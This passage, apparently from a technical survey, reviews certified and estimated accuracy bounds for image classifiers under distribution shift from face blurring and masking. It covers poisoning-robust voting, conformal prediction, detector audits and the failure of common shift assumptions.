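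A developer could remove the mismatch between clean pictures and published pictures with masked-out faces by also masking out the faces in every clean picture before classifying it. If the masks and fill colour match those in the published pictures, the two versions become identical inputs. The network loses the information under the mask in both cases.

The certificates also cover an attacker whose average change per image is limited but who concentrates the changes on the images that are easiest to alter. Under such an attack, an unprotected network's accuracy was much lower than the certified accuracy. Computing a certificate for the population took about 25 seconds with 100,000 noisy samples.

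### A bound that needs only the error rate

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need no smoothing and no access to the network's internals. If the error rate on the old population is e and the Hellinger distance is at most h, then

```
new error ≤ e + 2C × √(e(1 − e)) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2e)

where C = √( h² (1 − h²)² (2 − h²) )
```

The formula holds when h² ≤ 1 − √e. It is easier to use when written with angles. If sin²(a) = e and cos(b) = 1 − h², the bound equals sin²(a + b). With an original error of 10% and h = 0.1, the angles are 18.4° and 8.1°, so the new error is at most sin²(26.5°), or about 20%.

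The angles come from representing each population as a vector of length 1, with an entry √p(x) for every labelled image x. The angle between the vectors for the original and new populations is at most b. A population's error rate is the squared length of the part of its vector made up of the entries for misclassified images, so the error rate is highest when the new vector is the original turned by b towards those entries.

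Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, and describe them as the first useful ones of this kind at that scale. In another experiment, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red in the training images, and the colours were swapped in the test images. The network learned to use colour as a shortcut for separating the two groups.

The bound was quite tight on mixtures of images with original and swapped colours. For example, a classifier that is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones has an error of 17% when 17% of the images have swapped colours, and the bound is 17% too.

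For hidden faces, the Hellinger bound is much looser than the altered-share bound, because it must also hold for populations in which images the network already gets wrong become much more common. If a network has 10% error and black boxes hide faces in 17% of the images, then h = 0.41 and the Hellinger bound on the error is 63%, while the altered-share bound is 27%.

The change from 50% to 80% people shows the same problem. Suppose a classifier has 10% error overall, with all of its mistakes on images of people. It is wrong on 20% of those images, so its error rises to 16% after the change. The Hellinger bound is 36%, because it also covers every other shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and add that the Hellinger distance between real image populations is generally hard to estimate from data.

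### Training for the worst population

Distributionally robust training looks for a model that does well on the worst population in a chosen set. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a set defined by Wasserstein distance. For each training picture x, they consider the penalised loss

```
φ(x) = maximum over x′ of [ loss(x′) − g × ‖x′ − x‖² ]
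```

The algorithm changes the picture in small steps to raise the expression in brackets, then trains the network on the changed picture with its original label. A larger g keeps the changes smaller. If r is the largest average squared change allowed, the certificate is

```
worst average loss ≤ g × r + average φ + sampling term
```

Suppose the loss on every picture is 0.2 and rises by 0.6 per unit of distance the picture is moved, and g = 2. The maximum is at a distance of 0.15, where φ = 0.2 + 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.245. With r = 0.15² = 0.0225, the bound without the sampling term is 0.045 + 0.245 = 0.29. This equals the loss after moving each picture by 0.15, so the certificate is tight for changes of the size used in training.

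The guarantee requires a smooth loss and a large enough g, so it covers only fairly small changes. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which turns negative values into zero, are not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues used a smoother unit. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network kept at least 99% accuracy on clean images. It did better than networks trained by other methods against small attacks, but worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

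Sinha and colleagues note that the sampling term may be too large for practical use, and they omit it from their plots. In a later comparison on artificial data, Weber and colleagues found that this certificate quickly became useless as the shift grew and was looser for larger networks.

Developers can limit the changes considered in training to one part of the picture by making the penalty infinite for changes elsewhere. This resembles partial obfuscation, but blacking out a face is usually too large a change for the guarantee to cover.

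### Changing the test images and changing the model

The bounds so far compare one model's performance on two populations, so they can limit acc(O→O) − acc(O→C), the difference in accuracy when the same obfuscation-trained model is tested on two kinds of image. The loss caused by obfuscating the training set is acc(C→C) − acc(O→C). The bounds cannot limit this loss, because obfuscating the training images produces a different model.

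The guarantees do cover the comparison between a network's accuracy on obfuscated and clean images, which helps a developer who has only obfuscated ones. ImageNet networks trained on blurred faces averaged 88.6% top-5 accuracy on blurred test images. The altered-share bound guarantees that they score at least 71.6% on clean test images, and they scored 88.4%.

Kumar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to "unlearnable" datasets, whose owners slightly alter the images so that models trained on them fail on clean images. If a smoothed model does well on altered validation images and the changes are small enough, the certificate guarantees that it also does fairly well on clean ones. In their experiments, smoothing brought accuracy on altered and clean images close together but lowered both substantially.

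Retraining can also change predictions for unaltered images, as it did for the Eskimo dogs. If the network were fixed, accuracy in that category could fall by no more than the share of its images that were altered, which is small because few of them contain human faces.

### Certificates for a changed training set

Some certificates do cover changes to the training images. Researchers developed them against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a training set. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a vote among networks that share no training images:

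1. Assign each training image to one of k groups, using a number computed from the image itself, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate network on each group.
3. Classify a test image by a vote among the k networks.

Adding or removing a training image affects only one group and therefore at most one vote. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in another group. If "dog" leads "cat" by 30 votes to 11, nine changes could at worst make the count 21 to 20, so "dog" would still win, and altering any four training images cannot change the prediction.

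The table shows the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Dataset | Training images | Networks | Accuracy | Certified changes | Altered images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 254 (0.4%) |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 10 (0.03%) |
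| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 4 (0.008%) |

Altering a sixth of CIFAR-10 would mean altering about 8,333 images, or 16,667 changes at two changes per image. With 50 groups, each network would have about 167 altered images in its training set, so every vote could change. The largest number of changes a certificate can cover is half the number of networks, so covering 16,667 would take more than 33,000 networks with about 1.5 training images each. With 1,000 networks, accuracy was already only 44.5%, and no certificate covered half of the test images.

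The certificate is so small partly because it must hold even if an attacker chooses the images. A publisher who knows which pictures contain faces could put them all in 9 of the 50 groups. The other 41 networks would then be identical whether or not the publisher hid the faces, so hiding them could not overturn a lead of more than 18 votes. But those 41 networks would train on almost no pictures of people and would be poor at recognising volleyball. Levine and Feizi do not test such a split.

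*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each training image in several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both this method and the one it improves are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the most data-efficient learner. In that case, better voting schemes may add little, and larger certificates would depend mainly on networks that learn from fewer images.

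### Following the changes through training

A different approach allows changes to many more images but limits the size of each change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper limit for every weight in a network. At each training step, the method calculates how far the permitted changes could push the update in either direction and widens the limits accordingly. A prediction is safe if the winning label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

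The test used retinal scans and retrained only the last layer of a network, in batches of 6,000 images. Changing the pixel values of about 500 images per batch by more than 0.02 pushed the guaranteed accuracy below that of the original network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about 5 grey levels out of 255. The method can therefore cover changes to about 8% of the images in a batch, but only changes much fainter than a black box.

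Sosnin and colleagues also compared their method's guarantees against wrong labels on MNIST with those of Deep Partition Aggregation, a voting method. The voting method's guarantees were stronger in every case, but training its 3,000 networks took about 20 hours, while their method took seconds.

The weight limits are often too wide because they allow every weight to take its worst value at once. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this by expressing the data changes, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the exact worst case for a fixed starting point and order of training examples. So far, they have done this only for linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only when at most five labels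 were wrong.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but it does not guarantee the network's accuracy. For a 90% guarantee, a developer could take 99 labelled images that the network did not train on and calculate, for each image, 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The 90th smallest of these results is the threshold. If it is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15.

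The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same population as the 99. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) drops this assumption by testing on the distorted images of ImageNet-C. The standard method missed its coverage target at every level of distortion. Methods that allow for a shift within a given Wasserstein distance kept coverage higher, and the most robust one met its target at the two mildest of five levels. The prediction sets grew steeply as the permitted distance increased, and all the methods got worse with stronger distortion.

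In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) try to reduce the shift before calculating the prediction sets. They reweight the labelled images and train the network's features so that the two populations look more alike. On six datasets, this cut the gap between target and actual coverage to as little as 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

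Another option is to calibrate on unlabelled new images, treating the network's own predictions as the correct labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this can fail because the predicted label always has the smallest score. The threshold therefore tends to be too low, and the sets may miss the correct label too often.

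Developers who know how the publisher will obfuscate the images can avoid the problem by obfuscating their labelled images in the same way. If a network trained on obfuscated images will process images from an ordinary camera, they need labelled clean images instead. The coverage guarantee holds however the network was trained, so changing the training set does not invalidate it. Certificates based on counting errors also need a fresh random sample from the population they cover, as Priye and colleagues note.

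When accuracy falls, the classifier then returns larger sets of labels. In the example of skiers and cyclists, if every face is hidden, the background identifies the right label only 80% of the time. Single labels cannot reach 90% coverage, so the classifier must often return both "skier" and "cyclist".

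## Assumptions about the shift that fail in practice

Every method for estimating or guaranteeing accuracy depends on an assumption about how the new images differ from the labelled ones. Seven of these assumptions matter for obfuscated images. Each fails in ordinary situations, although a narrower version often holds.

### Each image keeps its label probabilities

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the label probabilities for any given image stay the same. Masking-out can break this assumption even when it holds for the clean images, because it can make two photographs with different labels identical.

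When images are obfuscated, the probability of a label given an image can differ between the test set and customers' photographs, even if each clean photograph has the same label in both. Suppose two photographs of a man at a fair differ only around the mouth. In one he is playing a harmonica, and in the other he is eating an ice lolly. A grey box over the face makes them identical. If 80% of the test images are the harmonica picture and the rest are the ice lolly picture, the boxed picture shows a harmonica with probability 0.8. If only 30% of the customers' photographs are the harmonica picture, that probability drops to 0.3.

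Importance weighting cannot correct for this. Both sets consist entirely of the same boxed picture, so its weight is 1. A classifier that answers "harmonica" has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but only 30% of its answers to customers are right.

Calculating the weights before the obfuscation solves the problem. The weights are 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 for the harmonica and 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 for the ice lolly, and the weighted accuracy is 0.80 × 0.375 = 30%. But to calculate them, the developer must know how common each clean photograph is among the customers' images, which is impossible if the customers' cameras hide faces before saving anything. Bounds based on total variation also remain valid, because they compare labelled images. The distance in this example is 0.5, and accuracy falls by exactly 50 points.

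Zhou and colleagues proved that covariate shift holds when only the share of hidden faces changes, provided that the masks are visible and that faces are hidden at random or for reasons that remain visible. Automatic detectors can violate the last condition. If a detector tends to miss dark faces, whether a face is hidden depends on its brightness, which nobody can see once a box covers the face.

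### The detector finds every face and plate

A publisher who describes a dataset as face-blurred relies on the detector to have found the faces. Anyone who uses the dataset to measure the accuracy lost by hiding faces relies on this too, because every face the detector missed stays unblurred in the training images.

Yang and colleagues checked their ImageNet annotations in 20 categories where they expected many errors. Ten were mammals, whose faces a detector may mistake for human ones, and ten were the categories with the most detected faces. Two graduate students inspected 50 images from each:

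| Errors in 1,000 images | Detector alone | After crowdworkers' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| false detections | 110 | 25 |
| missed faces | 43 | 19 |

The crowdworkers corrected 77% of the false detections but only 56% of the misses. In the volleyball pictures, the detector missed ten faces, and five were still missing after the corrections. Error rates across all of ImageNet should be much lower, because these categories were the hard ones.

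False detections can reduce accuracy without protecting anyone. The detector made 32 false detections in the 50 gorilla pictures, and blurring a gorilla's face hides features that help identify the species. Mahloujifar and colleagues used a detector without crowdworkers, which may help explain why their ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than the one in the earlier study.

Web-scale datasets are too large to check every image by hand. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-caption pairs behind *DataComp*. CommonPool's download tool blurs every face found by a detector called SCRFD. The auditors ran Amazon's commercial detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Amazon's detector reported a face and SCRFD reported none. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and confirmed real human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings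 or false alarms.

Scaling this up to the entire collection gives 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. The true number is probably higher, because the audit could not find faces that both detectors missed, and it did not count images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. SCRFD detected faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, and *DataComp* measured its precision at 76%, so the 854 images are about 4% of those with a face.

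Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. But Hong and colleagues also found clear, high-quality faces among those missed. Of 139 pictures of people whose captions or visible text gave a full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 had no face box.

In *DataComp*, models trained on the blurred images could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. The paper suggests that the models might use cues outside the face or learn from faces that the detector missed. The misses found in the audit make the second explanation more plausible, but the audit does not test it.

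The choice of anonymisation software makes a large difference for driving data. Buettner and colleagues compared several tools on 300 frames from their own recordings, containing 349 faces and 610 number plates, and on PP4AV, a public driving dataset. They counted a face or plate as protected if the tool covered at least 80% of its labelled box.

| Tool | Faces protected | False face regions | Plates protected | PP4AV plates protected |
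|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur, default threshold (0.9) | 42.7% | 3 | 40.7% | 13.0% |
| EgoBlur, threshold 0.5 | 59.9% | 148 | 63.8% | 34.1% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 486 | 73.0% | 87.9% |
| deface (faces only) | 96.6% | 414 | – | – |
| Buettner and colleagues' pipeline | 97.1% | 149 | 93.4% | 95.5% |

(The first three score columns are for the team's own recordings.)

At its default threshold, EgoBlur left more than half of the faces and plates unprotected. Its developers built it for recordings from camera glasses, not street scenes. The comparison also somewhat favours the last row, because Buettner and colleagues set their own thresholds on the same recordings. PP4AV is the fairer test because they didn't use it for tuning.

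Detected faces are not always covered. UrbanAnonymizer located 99.1% of the faces in PP4AV but protected only 82.1%, partly because PP4AV's labelled boxes enclose the entire head. The pipeline normally ignores faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels. Removing that limit protected another 37 faces in PP4AV but also added about 28,000 false regions.

A detector can still be good enough if the publisher measures how many faces it misses. This requires labelling a random sample of the actual images by hand, choosing the detector's threshold on one part of the sample, and reporting the share of faces missed on the rest.

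### Misses that differ between groups of people

A face detector's average miss rate can hide large differences between groups. If the detector misses some groups' faces more often, those groups are less protected. They would also be overrepresented among the clear faces left in the training images, which would change what a network learns.

*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested commercial and academic face detectors on distorted photographs. Errors were generally more common in dim light and for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine.

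More recent results suggest the pattern depends on the detector. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting adults who described their own age, ancestry and pronouns. Face detectors were consistently more accurate for people who use "she" than for those who use "he". For one detector, RetinaFace, this was partly because baldness makes a face harder to detect.

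The worst-served group differed by detector. RetinaFace did worst on people who use "he" and have fairly light skin and African ancestry. MTCNN did worst on people who use "he" and have medium skin and European ancestry. In whole-person detection, accuracy was higher for darker skin in the new dataset but for lighter skin in an older one, FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to how much of the body was visible. In pictures that showed most of the body, one of the detectors had no significant gap between skin tones.

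Children may be at particular risk, but this dataset includes only adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they did much worse on children, while results for light and dark skin were balanced overall. In CommonPool, the missed faces were darker in the image and appeared younger than the blurred ones, but the ages were software estimates, which Hong and colleagues consider unreliable. Because studies disagree about age and skin tone, publishers cannot use another detector's results to infer which groups their own misses, and have to count the misses by group.

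### Training and use share one operator and strength

Retraining recovers most accuracy when the finished model receives images altered in the same way as its training images. But "blurred faces" can describe very different pictures. Three published settings give these results for a face region 60 pixels wide and 80 high:

| Setting | σ, pixels | Contrast left in stripes 40 pixels apart |
|---|---|---|
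| Hukkelås and Lindseth | 7 | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 29% |
| Buettner and colleagues | 24 | 0.08% |

(The second row treats the blur radius as σ and assumes that this is the largest face in the picture.)

A network trained on the first kind of image can learn from the coarse shading of a face, which has almost disappeared in the third kind. Such a change can matter a lot, as it did for the VGG-16 network fine-tuned only on heavy defocus and then tested on camera shake.

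The share of hidden faces can also change, for example if the publisher lowers the detector's threshold. When the conditions for covariate shift hold, this change should do less harm than switching operators, because the best prediction rule stays the same.

A developer who knows the new obfuscation operator can apply it to labelled images and measure the loss. If suppliers use different blur strengths, the developer can remove the effect of those differences by covering all the blurred regions with one constant colour, both in training and in use. This removes any information that the blur preserved, and it requires the positions of the regions, which some publishers release with their data.

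### Artificial distortions stand in for natural shift

Collecting and labelling new photographs is expensive, so researchers often add blur, noise or fog to an existing test set instead. They assume that a model that stays accurate on these distorted images will also stay accurate on photographs from new cameras and places.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on any test set, so the team first removed this effect. They defined effective robustness as

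ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the score that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would get on the new set. If ordinary models with 76% on ImageNet score 64% on new photographs, a model with 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of one point.

Effective robustness to artificial distortions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set, so it explained about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to Gaussian blur and brightness changes predicted robustness to natural shifts better than robustness to most other distortions did, but training on blurred or brightness-adjusted images gave models no substantial advantage on new datasets.

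The only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and it did not always work. One of the best models lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its standard accuracy. Another, trained on about 300 times as many images as usual, showed no gain.

Some results were positive. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, a model trained with artificial distortions had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that carefully chosen sets of distortions predict natural robustness better than the standard benchmarks do.

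The exact correlations may differ for today's large models, since the 204 models date from 2020 or earlier. A newer problem is that the standard distortions resemble pictures in web training data, as the LAION-C study found.

Face obfuscation is a special case because it is an artificial change. Blurring the faces in a labelled test set reproduces what the publisher does, so it properly measures the loss due to blurring, but not the loss due to new streets, cameras or weather. A company can separate the two by labelling a sample of its own photographs and testing the model on them with and without the blur. The total loss may not equal the sum of the two, since the same blur reduces accuracy more if the new photographs contain more close-up faces.

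### Accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on new ones

Developers often train several models, keep the one with the highest accuracy on test images that resemble the training images, and expect it to be the best on other kinds of images too. There is good evidence for this. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two accuracies on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, across network designs, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

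On Camelyon17, the relationship between accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on a new one can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, to produce 1,000 models. Among models built on the same pretrained network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals nearly always went with lower accuracy on the new one. The differences in accuracy on the familiar hospitals were small, but the trend became obvious when the team trained more models to rely on deliberately varied features.

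The trade-off disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and included only the models trained for ten passes. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared many network designs, which often behave alike, instead of following each network through training. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

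Wrong labels can cause the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut cue for the label. With correct labels, accuracy on familiar and new images rose together. They then corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on new ones. Among networks that did not fit every label, the correlation was weaker but still positive.

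To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details that set that picture apart. In a simplified example, a network gives 100 such details a weight of 0.1 each and classifies a picture correctly with a score of 1, where any score above zero is correct. If the new images shift every detail by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, to −4, which makes the answer wrong. With only ten such details, the score would fall to 0.5 and the answer would still be right. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for linear classifiers. In their simulations, when some labels were wrong, more training data made the problem worse because it also added more wrong labels to fit.

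Obfuscated datasets can contain shortcut cues, such as patches over people, and wrong labels, such as labels for objects that a generator has erased. Suppose half of the pictures contain a person, and grey patches cover the heads of 80% of those people. A classifier that detects people by the patches is right on 90% of the obfuscated pictures, while one that detects them by their legs is right on 80%. On clean pictures, the first drops to 50% and the second stays at 80%, so selecting the model with the higher accuracy on obfuscated pictures gives the worse model for clean ones.

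Accuracy on familiar images is a reasonable first filter when the labels are reliable and no strong shortcut is present. For the final choice, developers should save each network at several stages of training and compare the versions on a few hundred labelled images from the intended setting.

### The inputs reveal the shift

Reweighting and label-free estimates can correct for a change only if it is detectable in the images or the model's outputs. Priye and colleagues compared a detectable change with an undetectable one, using a system that answers only when it is confident. The data were written requests to a digital assistant, some outside the topics it covers, and the target was for 90% of the answers to be correct.

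The first experiment raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. The second left the requests unchanged but turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors, which is a purely conditional shift.

| Change | Repair | Answers correct | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| more out-of-scope requests | none | 75.3% | not given |
| more out-of-scope requests | exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
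| more out-of-scope requests | estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| conditional shift, 5% | new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| conditional shift, 10% | new labels | no certificate | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the first change, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Computing the exact weights also required knowing the true share of out-of-scope requests. With estimated weights, the system answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

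Reweighting could not help with the conditional shift because the requests looked the same as before, like the photographs of white vans in the earlier example. New labels helped when the shift was small, though they cut the number of requests answered by about half. Even with labels for 5% of the traffic, monitoring detected only 11.3% of conditional shifts of 2.5% within 2,000 checks. The requests were text and the conditional shift was artificial, so these percentages do not apply to photographs.

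Shortcut cues make label-free accuracy estimates unreliable even when the mix of images visibly changes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that predict accuracy without labels and found that they failed when the mix of groups changed and group membership was strongly linked to the label. Five methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, when tested on separate categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that has no such link. Label-free estimates are therefore least trustworthy for datasets in which the masks correlate with the label, as in "When the obfuscation itself predicts the label".

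Labels from a random sample of the new images reveal both kinds of shift, although small changes require many of them.

### The true shift lies inside the certified set

Black boxes over faces lie far outside the sets that most noise-based certificates cover. Patch certificates fit face obfuscation better, but they usually allow only one altered region.

Anonymisation software often alters many regions of an image. On PP4AV, UrbanAnonymizer marked 46,097 face regions that matched no labelled face, or about 14 per frame. Suppose a developer shrinks a frame to 224 by 224 pixels and uses band voting with bands 19 pixels wide. Even a region one pixel wide touches 19 bands, so 14 regions spread across the frame can touch all 224 bands. No lead in the vote is then large enough to certify the prediction, even though the regions may cover only a tiny part of the picture.

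Guarantees for whole populations depend on a distance that developers often cannot measure. The altered-share bound avoids this problem because a publisher can count the altered images, including those with false detections. But it does not cover differences between the publisher's photographs and those the model will be used on.

A small labelled sample can show that a certified set is too narrow. A fixed model's accuracy can change by no more than the total variation distance between two distributions, so the model that lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 shows that ImageNetV2 is at least about 0.075 from the original test set, apart from sampling error. A certificate for distances up to 0.05 would not have covered ImageNetV2, even though its collectors tried to reproduce the original test set. If a model loses no accuracy, the certified set may still be too narrow, because the model may not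 use the cues that changed.
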